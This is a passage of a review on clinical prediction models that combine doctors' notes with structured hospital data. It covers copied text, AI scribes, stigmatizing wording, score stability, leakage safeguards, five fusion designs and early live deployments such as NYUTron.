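Whether an entry exists can also be informative, because nurses may assess some patients more often than others. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, a study of falls in hospital, tests for this by comparing four models: one with all the nursing data, one with none, one with only markers for whether nurses filled in each field, and one with those markers and basic demographic data. If the markers alone predict falls nearly as well as the full assessments, the full model has mostly learned whom the nurses chose to assess.

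### Copied and templated text

Copying text from an old note gives old information a new date. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 60,127 progress notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. In notes by resident physicians (doctors in specialist training), 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates and 16% was typed or dictated. The copied share rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022.

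A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 of the residents' notes with orders, drug records and scan reports. The copied text contained 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Omissions, such as a current antibiotic missing from the plan, made up 61% of the errors. The reviewer did not check newly typed text for comparison, so copying may not have caused all the errors.

The 58 outdated statements are more clearly a result of copying, and they were more common in notes with more copied text. One note recorded that a patient's oxygen measurement had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. But the measurement had fallen and the team had restarted the drug since that sentence was first written. A model that treated this sentence as current would underestimate the patient's risk.

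Removing repeated text has little effect on some predictions. Cahoon and colleagues built a program called TRACE that uses the record system's logs to find the template or earlier note each passage came from. It deletes templated passages of at least 50 characters and keeps only the first copy of repeated passages. In a random Stanford sample, this removed 47% of the text, and F1 scores for predicting five-year survival, severe bleeding after childbirth and readmission changed by −0.011 to +0.018.

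These results make it unlikely that copied text greatly distorts predictions over weeks or years. They are less reassuring about predictions for the next few hours, when an outdated sentence about dobutamine matters most. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) addresses decisions about mechanical ventilation, where new and repeated text need to be treated separately. It reports an improvement from removing the repeated text.

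Copied text can also inflate test scores. If one of a patient's notes is in the training data and a near-copy is in the test data, the model can recognize the patient. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping all of a patient's notes on one side of the train-test split and reporting how many test notes resemble a training note at each level of similarity.

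### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to edit and sign. A prediction model trained on notes that people wrote may then receive a different kind of text.

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in 20,302 annual check-ups in Massachusetts. GPT-4o read each note and scored six groups of psychiatric symptoms from 0 to 10.

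| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, characters | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 |
| Negative mood and related symptoms | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Sleep, energy and arousal | 2.84 | 2.43 | 2.05 |
| Patients' own depression questionnaire | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Visits with a depression code | 9% | 12% | 12% |

Across the six groups of symptoms, notes written with an AI scribe scored 31% to 51% higher than notes written without a scribe, although the patients' own questionnaire scores were the same on average. Note length does not fully explain the difference, because human scribes' notes were longer but scored lower. The AI scribes may have captured real complaints that busy doctors leave out. Whether or not they did, a model trained on older notes would overestimate these patients' symptoms relative to the patients it learned from.

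Depression codes moved in the opposite direction, so a model that used only the table would have found less depression. The comparison was not randomized, and slightly fewer patients in the AI scribe group had a recent depression code to begin with (17%, against 20% in the group with no scribe), which may account for part of the difference.

AI scribes also make errors that a prediction model would process as if they were facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31% of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one such consultation, the clinician had said that an examination was impossible, but the note contained an examination section describing the patient's rash.

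The 31% is hard to compare with other error rates. AI models judged the candidate errors, and changing only their instructions from strict to lenient raised the share they accepted from 9% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes contained a failure. The notes were also unedited drafts, so a clinician might have corrected some of the mistakes before signing.

AI scribes may reduce some existing problems with notes. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency notes drafted with AI contained less text copied from earlier notes, although the study did not check their accuracy. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the notes were longer but recorded fewer symptom variables, partly because doctors did not describe their examinations aloud in enough detail. Martin-Loeches and Cai conclude that hospitals need to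 monitor the text entering a model as well as its predictions, because monitoring the structured data would not detect a change in how notes are written.

### Judgemental wording and small changes of phrasing

A note can describe a fact neutrally or in a way that blames the patient. Mrs. Marsh's doctor wrote that she "ran out of water tablets", but another might have written "noncompliant with diuretics". *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording affects language models.

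Clinical experts wrote one neutral case each for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced neutral phrases with up to 21 phrases that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, but left the vital signs and test results unchanged. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose among four treatment options for each version. The least active option scored 0, the two intermediate options 50 and the most comprehensive 100.

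All nine models chose less intensive treatment when the case was described in judgemental language. A single judgemental sentence changed decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Letting the models reason at length reduced the effect somewhat. Having them first rewrite the case in neutral language was less effective.

Only the wording differed between cases, so the design gives strong evidence that wording caused the change. The evidence about the size of the effect in practice is weaker, because the cases were synthetic and few real notes contain 21 such phrases. The scale also assumes that more treatment is better, which is debatable when the highest-scoring option is a large dose of an opioid. Finally, the models were tested on choosing treatments, so the results may not apply to models trained on outcomes. Such a model might learn to ignore a judgemental phrase, or might learn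 that doctors use it about patients who receive worse care.

AI scribes are unlikely to solve this, because clinicians add judgemental words when they edit the drafts. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed. The share of sections with at least one potentially stigmatizing term rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. Both figures are probably far too high, because the word list included "control", which made up 35% of the matches in the drafts and is usually neutral ("blood pressure under control"). The direction of change is more informative than either figure, as clinicians added 7,253 terms and removed 4,014. Their additions included "refused", "poor historian" and "apparently".

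Phrasing can affect a model's accuracy even when it carries no judgement. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retells medical examination questions in the voices of different patients, and clinical language models are less accurate on the retold versions. Using a language model to rewrite the patient's words is a risky remedy because it can add plausible but false details. The patients' stories in this study were synthetic. Because clinicians write most of the text in hospital records, the result is more relevant to systems that read patients' messages or transcripts.

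### CAREBench and risk scores that flip

A hospital may recalculate a patient's risk every few minutes. If the score jumps from 20% to 60% and back while the patient's condition stays the same, staff will soon stop trusting it. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, built a benchmark called CAREBench to measure this. They add or remove the latest measurements, recalculate the risk and compare scores at most ten minutes apart:

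L = average of |risk at t − risk at t′| / |t − t′|.

For example, a value of 0.3 per hour is a change of 5 percentage points in ten minutes. CAREBench also counts how often a patient's score crosses the alert threshold.

| Task | Model | AUROC | L, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 12 hours | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.812 | 0.010 |
| Death within 12 hours | Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.861 | 0.304 |
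| Sepsis | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.689 | 0.049 |
| Sepsis | Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.615 | 0.138 |
| Dangerously high potassium | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.624 | 0.018 |
| Dangerously high potassium | Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.717 | 10.7 |

Qwen3-32B, the only language model tested by prompting, was the least stable model on all six tasks, but it was the best at predicting death. Its instability on the potassium task was equivalent to a jump of 18 percentage points between readings one minute apart. On the sepsis task, it was only about three times as unstable as the tree-based models, although Keoliya and colleagues describe its instability as ten times that of the other models.

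The measure penalizes every change, including a correct response to a sudden deterioration. A model that always gave every patient the same risk would have a perfect score. One of the trained networks came close, with an L of 0.0001 for death, but its AUROC was the lowest of all the models at 0.711. The trees also had an advantage because they received summary statistics of 30 measurements, so one new reading changed their input very little.

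CAREBench provides little direct evidence about notes. Only its death prediction task included any text, which was the latest radiology report. The benchmark's results mainly show that adding a few numbers to the prompt can abruptly change a prompted model's stated risk. A hospital could require two high scores in a row before sending an alert, but this would delay each warning.

### Other hospitals, later years and other languages

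Doctors' writing habits differ between hospitals, and a model can wrongly treat a local habit as a sign of risk. *Automated Prediction of Glasgow Coma Scale Scores From Unstructured Electronic Health Records* reports that a model predicting scores on this scale of consciousness performed worse when built at a single hospital, even though both hospitals in the study were in the same region. The model also used terms about whether to resuscitate the patient, which partly reflect the patient's wishes. Hospitals may discuss and record those wishes differently.

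Models that use structured data can also perform poorly in new settings. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite an external test of a commercial sepsis model used at hundreds of hospitals. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed 67% of sepsis cases.

A model can also fail over time at the hospital where it was developed. *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information* uses a good design for detecting this in child psychiatry, developing models on referrals from 2013 to 2019 and testing them on referrals from 2022 to 2025. It also reports how the outcomes and the referring departments changed, which helps readers judge whether poor results reflect a failing model or a different group of patients.

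Evidence about languages other than English is scarce. Most research on the tone of notes comes from two North American datasets, and Martin-Loeches and Cai treat transfer elsewhere as an open question. Even in English, tools trained on product reviews and social media do badly on clinical notes, where "patient comfortable", for instance, may describe somebody who is dying. These tools' ratings had correlations of 0.28 to 0.46 with clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.62 to 0.84 for tools built for clinical text.

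### Safeguards and their gaps

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off by filing time | Notes, codes and results that reached the record too late | Decisions and forecasts filed in time; later edits, if the system keeps only the final version |
| Excluding types of note | Discharge summaries and other documents written with hindsight | The same information in progress notes |
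| Dropping the last 24 or 48 hours | Most announcements of a decision | Decisions made earlier; also loses the hours when a warning could matter most |
| Removal tests | Dependence on cues that researchers have thought of | Unknown cues, and hints in the remaining words |
| Silent running on live data | Inputs that arrive late or not at all | Clinicians' reactions, and later changes in how they write |

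Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting data by filing time, which is when the record system stored them. This is the most important safeguard, but researchers cannot always apply it. MIMIC has no filing times for its diagnosis codes, so a careful study has to leave out all of the current admission's codes.

Researchers can avoid some leakage when they build the dataset. Turtel and colleagues wrote each question only from notes made before the prediction time, so the question cannot contain information from after that time. An earlier note may still include a plan to insert a breathing tube that evening, and the model would be right to predict the procedure.

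A removal test is more convincing when researchers also delete the same number of random words to measure how much any deletion hurts performance. They should mask the test notes as well as the training notes, and try removing whole sentences. Another useful check is to deliberately give a control model leaked information. *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* describes a control model that kept measurements from after the outcome and reached an AUROC above 0.98. If a supposedly clean model scores nearly as high, researchers should suspect that their filter has failed.

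In silent running, the model makes predictions from live data but nobody on the ward sees them. This is the only one of these safeguards that tests the model on information as it actually arrives. If a doctor files the morning note at 14:50, the model cannot use it for the noon prediction. Silent running cannot show how much the model adds to the forecasts clinicians have already written in the notes. Measuring that still requires comparing the model's predictions with the clinicians' own estimates.

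## Experiments that combine notes and tables

A model predicting whether Mrs. Marsh will return to hospital could use both her creatinine, which appears only in the table, and her lapsed treatment, which appears only in the note. Researchers combine the two inputs in five main ways, which differ in when they turn text into numbers. This affects how much training each design needs and what a person can check before anyone acts on the result.

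| Design | Path from note to prediction | Local training on known outcomes | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted fields | A language model fills in fields, which become extra columns in the table | Prediction model | Each value and its quoted passage |
| Joined embeddings | An embedding model turns the note into hundreds of numbers, which become extra columns | Prediction model | Little besides the final probability |
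| Combined scores | One model reads the note, another reads the table, and a formula merges their probabilities | Both models and the formula | The two probabilities before the merger |
| Single prompt | Software writes the table as text, and a language model reads it with the note | None, or further training of the language model | The prompt and the model's explanation |
| Calculator | A language model looks up inputs in the table and notes and sends them to an established risk formula | None | Every input, the formula and the result |

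### Adding extracted fields to the table

A language model reads the notes filed before the prediction time and fills in a fixed set of fields, with "not mentioned" as a possible value. Software adds these fields to the table. A standard method, such as logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees, then learns from past patients how much weight to give each field.

Suppose a model with only the table gives Mrs. Marsh a readmission risk of 17%. The hospital adds a field for patients who have stopped taking a prescribed drug, using the extractor from the earlier worked example with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. In that example, 20% of flagged patients and 10.2% of unflagged patients returned. If the flag is unrelated to the other columns, logistic regression gives it a weight of

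logit(0.20) − logit(0.102) = −1.39 + 2.18 = 0.79.

An unflagged patient with the same table as Mrs. Marsh has a risk of 15%, or −1.73 on the logit scale. Her flag raises the score to −0.94, a risk of 28%. With a perfect extractor, the flag's weight would be 1.35 and her risk about 40%. The actual weight is smaller because half of the flagged patients are still taking their drugs.

A nurse can check the flag against its quoted passage ("Ran out of water tablets 2 wks ago") before the model uses it. A confirmed flag should carry more weight than an unconfirmed one, so the hospital should store "confirmed" as a separate value and train the model on it. This design's main limitation is that it discards any information that has no field, such as the daughter's worry.

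### Joining embeddings to the table

Researchers can convert a note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text, without choosing which fields to extract. Each number becomes a column in the table alongside values such as creatinine and age, and the prediction model learns from all the columns together. In a small dataset, some of the embedding columns will correlate with the outcome by chance, so researchers often compress the embedding first.

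Patro, Subhadarsani and Badam (2026), in *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction*, reduced 768 columns to 32 using singular value decomposition, which finds the combinations of columns that vary most between patients. These combinations kept 94.6% of the variation. When the team used 128 uncompressed columns instead, the Brier score worsened from 0.098 to 0.140. However, compression could lose a rare but important statement, such as one about uncollected tablets, because it may account for very little of the variation.

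A nurse cannot check an embedding the way she can check a flag. Two of the 15 most influential predictors in Patro and colleagues' model were embedding dimensions called "bert_dim_15" and "bert_dim_29", and a doctor can't learn anything about the patient from these names.

### Combining the scores of separate models

A hospital can also train one model on tables and another on notes, then merge their probabilities. Suppose the table model gives Mrs. Marsh a risk of 17%, the note model gives her 35%, and the average risk among all patients is 12%. A general formula for the combined risk q is

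logit(q) = logit(r) + w₁[logit(p₁) − logit(r)] + w₂[logit(p₂) − logit(r)],

where r is the average risk, p₁ and p₂ are the risks from the table and the note, and w₁ and w₂ are weights.

| Method | Mrs. Marsh's combined risk |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the two probabilities | 26% |
| Formula with both weights set to 1 | 45% |
| Formula with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 | 30% |

Both models receive information about her diabetes and her intravenous diuretic. Weights of 1 treat the note and the table as independent evidence, so the 45% counts those facts twice. Fitting the weights to known outcomes corrects for the overlap (the 0.8 and 0.6 are invented). The hospital should fit them on patients who were in neither model's training data, because a model that has memorized its training patients would otherwise get too much weight.

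A simpler way to combine two predictions, p₁ and p₂, is a weighted average, αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂. *ReToP* (Lovon-Melgarejo, Damase-Michel and colleagues, 2026) uses one to merge a prediction from a patient's table with a prediction from a version of the same table rewritten by a language model. The paper did not use clinical notes, but the same formula can combine a prediction from notes with one from a table.

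With separate models for notes and tables, the table model still works when a patient has no note. A hospital can also run the note model only when the table leaves the risk uncertain, as one sepsis system does. But merging the two models' scores loses information about combinations of facts. For example, a patient who has an active furosemide prescription but isn't taking the drug is in danger, though neither fact is concerning by itself. A model can learn this only if it receives both facts.

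### Using one prompt or a calculator

A language model that receives the table and the note in one prompt can in principle detect such combinations, but a long table may crowd out the important facts. Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues therefore train a language model to rewrite the table as a shorter description and reward it for descriptions that improve the prediction. In *Decode Like a Clinician*, Fadlon, Dov and colleagues study how to include earlier laboratory tests and vital signs with their times.

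The way the model gives its answer also matters. Lübeck, Wildberger and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction from Heterogeneous Data using Large Language Models*, asked a model whether a patient would have a major cardiovascular event within ten years. They did not have it write a percentage. They took the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next word and calculated

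risk = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)].

This gives a continuous score, so it avoids the ties that probably lowered the language models' AUROCs in the KAMELEON study. A person can read the prompt and any explanation the model writes, but the explanation may not describe how the model produced the score.

In the calculator design, the language model collects the inputs and ordinary software calculates the risk. For PREVENT, an American formula for cardiovascular risk, the model would look up cholesterol, blood pressure and kidney function in the table, and take smoking status from the note if the table lacks it. Lübeck and colleagues' results support leaving the arithmetic to a formula. Given the same basic risk factors, PREVENT had an AUROC of 0.727, while a language model without training on outcomes reached 0.616. The language models were small, so a leading model from 2026 might do much better.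 Established formulas also vary, and another American score reached only 0.660 on the same people.

A correct formula can still give a meaningless result. Mrs. Marsh should not receive a PREVENT score, because the formula estimates the risk of a first cardiovascular event and she already has heart failure. Mixed-up units can also cause errors, since her creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL is about 141 in micromoles per liter, the unit many countries use. The software has to check eligibility and units, and should not calculate a score when an input is missing. The closest tested example among the studies described so far is Vera Zúñiga's emergency scores, which ordinary code calculated from inputs that a language model had labelled. However, those inputs came from text and a simulated doctor instead of a hospital table.

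### Evidence from before large language models

Researchers combined notes and tables long before they could prompt a language model. Seinen, Fridgeirsson and colleagues (2022), in *Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models*, reviewed 126 studies published up to March 2021, which covered 145 prediction problems. Most of the models used word counts, extracted concepts or early embeddings. For each problem, the reviewers compared the AUROCs of the best reported model for each type of input.

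Models with both inputs beat models with only structured data across 54 problems (t = 6.76) and models with only text across 34 problems (t = 5.49). Text-only models and models with only structured data did not differ significantly, although the difference varied widely between problems. Text did better relative to structured data in surgery than in intensive care, where monitors and laboratories produce frequent structured measurements.

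A t statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error. A value of 6.76 over 54 problems means the average gain from adding text was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains. If the gains followed a bell curve, adding text would have helped in roughly four out of five problems. The t statistic does not measure the average gain in AUROC points, so many of the improvements may have been small.

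The review probably overestimates the benefit of adding text. A team that tries several methods and reports the best one is more likely to get a good result by chance than a team that fits one structured model. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a text model that failed. Only two of the 126 studies tested their models at other sites, where the AUROC fell by 0.023 to 0.079.

A later experiment by members of the same group avoided some of these problems. In *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes*, Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2023) trained models for four tasks, using seven sets of inputs and three algorithms for each task, and reported all 84 models. They trained the models on patients from practices that used one record system, then tested them on other patients from those practices and on patients from practices that used a different system.

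| Task | Cases | Events | Median words per case | Did combining help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 55,152 | 5,736 | 2,207 | Yes |
| First end-of-life conversation within a year | 34,359 | 1,490 | 430 | Yes |
| Asthma attack within two years | 12,385 | 4,827 | 318 | No |
| Death within two years of a diagnosis of chronic obstructive lung disease | 2,067 | 194 | 430 | No |

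(The counts are for the practices that supplied the training data.)

Text alone outperformed the structured record for predicting readmission. Patients in that task had about as many coded events as patients in the other tasks but far more text, mainly because of letters between hospital and practice. Words with large weights included "CT", "oncology" and "tumor", so the letters probably contained hospital findings that the practice had not coded.

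For asthma attacks, the words with the largest weights included three steroid names, such as prednisone. Prescription records already list these drugs, which may explain why the text added so little. The negative result for lung disease is weaker evidence, because the local test set contained only about 48 deaths, too few to reliably detect a modest improvement.

In the end-of-life task, "palliative" was among the most influential words, so the model may have been detecting plans that a doctor had already begun to make. Not all the gains in the two successful tasks were statistically significant, and they did not always appear in both groups of practices. Still, testing on a different record system makes these results more convincing than those of most studies in the review.

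### Extracted fields and embeddings on the same patients

The choice between fields and embeddings is easiest to judge when researchers test both on the same patients. In *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025) used both to predict whether cancer would return within five years in 147 men treated for prostate cancer at Stanford.

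The table contained demographic data, a score for other illnesses and the highest level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker of prostate cancer. The biopsy reports added the amount of cancer in each of 12 tissue samples. Doctors and data scientists spent about a year defining these facts and extracting them by hand. The team also built SNOW, a system in which several language-model agents propose fields, extract them, check a sample against the notes, then keep, revise or drop each field.

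| Input to the prediction model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Table | 0.691 |
| Table and the doctors' fields, extracted by a language model | 0.732 |
| Table and fields that SNOW chose and extracted | 0.761 |
| Table and the doctors' fields, extracted by hand | 0.771 |
| Table and whole-text representations (14 methods) | None better than the table alone |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SNOW matched the manual work and significantly outperformed the table. But only 11 of the 147 men had a recurrence. The team repeated the analysis with 50 random splits, but every split used the same 11 recurrences, so this does not show how the results would vary with new patients. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.87 for the table and 0.59 to 0.93 for SNOW. The differences may be real, but the study has too few recurrences to establish them.

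The experiment was also a very hard test for embeddings, because each model had only about seven recurrences to learn from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings might do better with a larger dataset. The result therefore suggests only that a few well-chosen fields are a better starting point when events are scarce. SNOW's fields also have names and values that a doctor can check.

*Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026) keeps laboratory results, a coma score and brain scan findings as table columns, and uses embeddings for the course of intensive care, surgery notes, medical history and demographic data. This division makes sense because a laboratory result is already a precise number, while a surgery note may describe severity in ways that no field captures. Tables alone performed about as well as embeddings alone.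 If the researchers chose the division using results from their test patients, the combined model's score will be somewhat too high.

### Notes that software generated from the table

A note can improve a prediction only if, for some patients,

P(outcome | table, note) ≠ P(outcome | table).

A note can add to a table only if it contains information about the outcome that the table lacks. A note that software writes from the table cannot do this, because it repeats facts from the table and adds only random variation. Two recent experiments used generated notes, which limits what they can show about combining inputs.

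Patro and colleagues predicted readmission for patients with diabetes, using 101,766 real hospital stays from 130 US hospitals. The free-text notes for these stays are not public, so a program wrote a note for each stay from its diagnosis, glucose status, other illnesses and drugs. The program also added Hindi phrases and negated symptoms to make extraction harder. The team used language models only to fill in fields and produce embeddings, and used gradient-boosted trees to predict readmission.

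| Input | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.6477 | 58.4% | 62.4% | 0.108 |
| Table and embeddings | 0.6383 | 61.7% | 57.4% | 0.121 |
| Table and extracted fields | 0.6465 | 58.1% | 62.2% | 0.109 |
| All three | 0.6375 | 66.7% | 51.6% | 0.098 |

Nearly all the increase in sensitivity that the team emphasizes, from 58.4% to 66.7%, came from flagging more patients. The full model found 178 more readmissions than the table model but also raised about 1,940 more false alarms. If the hospital had kept the table model and flagged the same number of extra patients at random, it would have found about 156 more readmissions.

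Patro and colleagues describe the full model as the best calibrated because it had the lowest Brier score of the four models. A rule that gave every patient the average risk of 10.7% would have scored 0.095, lower than all four. The models probably scored worse than this rule because training gave readmitted patients extra weight, which pushes the predicted probabilities up.

The notes contained nothing that was missing from the table, so the influential embedding dimensions "bert_dim_15" and "bert_dim_29" must have repeated facts from the table in another form. The team is therefore wrong to conclude from their influence that the notes added new signals. The experiment is more useful as a control that shows the effect of adding text with no new information. Adding extracted fields hardly changed the AUROC, and adding embeddings lowered it by about 0.01.

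On 500 of the mixed-language notes, requiring the model to provide a supporting passage reduced invented symptoms from 1.74 per note to zero. However, more than half of the symptoms it extracted were still wrong, and it missed about 60% of the symptoms in the notes.

Lübeck and colleagues studied 467,063 UK Biobank participants, about 7.5% of whom developed cardiovascular disease within ten years. They wrote each participant's structured data as a list of labelled values and trained Mistral-7B on these lists and the known outcomes. With the basic risk factors, the model reached an AUROC of 0.738, the same as gradient-boosted trees.

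The team then had a language model write short clinical summaries from the structured data of 40,000 participants who were not in the training set. The trained model's AUROC on these summaries was 0.685, and it rose to 0.697 after further training on ten of them. Starting from the original Mistral-7B, the team needed more than 1,000 summaries to do as well. This result is useful for hospitals that have many structured records but few notes with known outcomes.

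The fall from 0.738 to 0.685 roughly measures the effect of changing the format. Some summaries replaced an exact body mass index with "obese" or a detailed exercise record with "very active". The comparison is imprecise because some summaries included more than the basic risk factors. Real notes would probably cause a larger drop, since doctors leave out facts, use abbreviations and copy old text.

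Lübeck and colleagues state that they generated the notes because no suitable dataset paired real notes with later outcomes. The abstract of *From Structured Data to Clinical Notes*, which seems to describe the same experiment, refers only to "clinical notes", so a reader could easily think that the researchers tested the model on notes written by doctors.

### Missing notes and damaged tables

Real patients often have no note of the type a model is designed to use. In *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care*, Ruan, Lan and colleagues (2025) combined real notes and tables from MIMIC-III and from surgical patients in Singapore. They turned every table entry, such as the patient's weight in kilograms, into a sentence and made an embedding of each sentence and each note. They then trained a neural network to combine the embeddings.

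| Prediction | Table only | Table and text |
|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-III (AUROC) | 0.844 | 0.855 |
| Length of intensive care stay, MIMIC-III (average error) | 2.96 days | 2.92 days |
| Length of surgery, Singapore (average error) | 49.5 minutes | 44.2 minutes |

Gradient-boosted trees given only the table scored 0.846 for predicting death, so the combined model beat this standard method by about 0.01. The test set contained roughly 900 deaths, so even this small gain is fairly credible. The relative improvement was larger for surgery, at 11%.

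Ruan and colleagues suggest that text helped less in MIMIC-III because about 65% of the text entries were missing, compared with 15% in Singapore. This may be part of the reason, but the hospitals and tasks also differed. The Singapore text included the proposed operation, which is a strong indicator of how long surgery will take, while the structured data contained broader facts, such as the surgical specialty.

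The team replaced each missing text with the sentence "There is no data available." This lets a model learn the average risk of patients without a note, which may differ from the risk of other patients. For example, someone who dies soon after arrival may never get a full nursing note. But if notes later go missing because a computer connection fails, the sentence becomes misleading, because the affected patients are no different from the others.

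Ruan and colleagues tested robustness by corrupting between 5% and 20% of the structured data while leaving the notes intact. The model with text generally lost less accuracy than the models without it, so notes can partly compensate for errors in a table. The test does not show how a model trained with notes performs without them.

Developers can prepare a model for missing inputs by hiding some inputs during training. Lübeck and colleagues trained one version of their model on a random selection of each participant's facts. It performed nearly as well as 11 specialist models, each trained on one particular set of inputs, while a model trained only on complete data did noticeably worse when facts were missing. A hospital could do the same with notes by leaving them out of the training records of a random share of patients.

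### When combining helps

Results from UK Biobank show how much overlap between inputs can reduce the value of extra information. Compared with the basic risk factors alone, adding past diagnosis codes raised the AUROC by 2.25%, self-reported medical history by 2.58%, genetic scores by 1.29% and lifestyle by 1.23%. These four gains add up to 7.35%, but adding all nine groups of extra information together raised the AUROC by only 4.9%. Gains in AUROC need not add up exactly even when the inputs are unrelated, but diagnosis codes and medical histories describe many of the same illnesses.

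Repeated facts do little harm when one model learns from all the columns together. If diabetes appears in both a code and an extracted field, training splits the weight between them, and the predicted risk stays about the same. Double counting is more likely when somebody adds scores without fitting weights, or when a prompted model treats two mentions of an illness as stronger evidence than one.

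If either the notes or the table already contains nearly everything useful, adding the other can make a prompted model's prediction worse. This happened in *ClinicRealm* when GPT-5 received measurements along with a discharge summary.

Before building a combined model, a hospital can check whether its notes are likely to help. It groups past patients by the readmission risk predicted from the table, such as 15% to 20%, and compares readmission rates within each group for patients with high and low scores from a note model. If the rates are the same, the notes add nothing that the note model can detect. If they differ, the hospital has a reason to combine the inputs, and the facts that led to high scores may suggest fields to extract from the notes.

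### Conflicts between a note and a table

Notes and tables sometimes contradict each other, and the more reliable source depends on the kind of fact.

| Disagreement | Sensible rule |
|---|---|
| Creatinine is 1.6 in the table and 1.2 in the note | Use the table, unless the note gives a reason to distrust the sample |
| The table lists furosemide as active, but the patient has run out | Use the note for what she takes and the table for what her doctor prescribed |
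| The problem list omits heart failure, but the note calls it likely | Record it as suspected, with the date |
| A form lists the patient as a non-smoker, but the note calls her an ex-smoker | Use "former", since a past habit is easy to leave out |
| The note says "no fever", but the table shows 38.9 °C an hour later | Keep both, because both can be true |

To apply such rules, software needs the time of each observation as well as the filing time. A progress note from this morning may contain yesterday's creatinine in a copied paragraph, and software that uses the note's date will replace a new result with an old one. Software should therefore date a repeated sentence by the earliest note that contains it.

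Some disagreements between notes and tables are worth keeping as model inputs. Mrs. Marsh was prescribed furosemide but is not taking it, and a rule that merged these two facts into one field would lose the most useful information in her record. Separate columns for the prescription, the patient's actual use and the disagreement between them would let the prediction model learn how the combination relates to the outcome.

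The five designs also differ in how visible a conflict between the note and the table is. With extracted fields or a calculator, ordinary code can apply a written rule and record which value it chose. Combined scores show that the note and the table imply different risks, but not which fact is responsible. With an embedding, the conflict is not visible at all. A prompted model can list contradictions if asked, but nobody can be sure that its prediction was based on the list.

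### Comparisons that researchers have not made

None of these experiments tests all five designs on the same patients. Wang and colleagues come closest, testing both extracted fields and embeddings, but they had only 11 events. Comparing results from different studies cannot replace such a test, because a change in the patients, the notes or the prediction time can easily shift an AUROC by more than the choice of design does. None of the experiments tests the full calculator design, in which a language model gathers the inputs from a real table and real notes.

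Tests at other hospitals are also scarce. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) reports that representations of notes transfer better between institutions and that medical codes complement them. The 2023 Dutch study tested transfer between record systems, but only within one country and one type of practice. Lübeck and colleagues tested their model on participants in the Framingham Heart Study in the United States, but used only structured data for that test.

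A fair comparison would test every design on the same real notes and tables, filed before the same cut-off time, and include several hundred outcome events. It would then repeat the test at a second hospital, report calibration as well as AUROC, and remove some of the notes to see which designs still work. It should also include a strong model that uses only the table.

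## Observations of systems in use

Unlike a system tested on stored records, a live system has to work with whatever staff have filed by the time it makes a prediction, and people who act on its output may change what happens next. Five systems that have run on live patient data differ considerably in their inputs and in the quality of the evidence about them.

| System | Inputs | When it runs | Who receives the output | Type of evidence |
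|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUTron, New York | Notes | Varies by task; at discharge for readmission | Meant for physicians and administrators | Trial with no comparison group |
| COMPOSER-LLM, San Diego | Tables, plus notes in uncertain cases | Hourly | Nobody during the study; meant for nurses | Silent run |
| Epic Deterioration Index, New Jersey | Tables | Every 15 minutes | Rapid response team | Before-and-after comparison |
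| Mount Sinai delirium model, New York | Tables and notes | Daily | Staff who screen for delirium | Before-and-after comparisons at two hospitals |
| Social needs engine, San Francisco | Tables and notes | No forecast | Social workers | Account of a deployment |

### NYUTron

NYUTron is a language model that NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital network, trained on its own clinical notes. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023) presents it as an alternative to tabular models, which hospitals seldom use because processing the data and deploying the models takes so much work. The team trained NYUTron further to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, a comorbidity score, length of stay, and whether an insurer would deny the claim. Its AUROCs on these five tasks ranged from 0.787 to 0.949, which the team reports as 5.36% to 14.7% better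 than traditional models.

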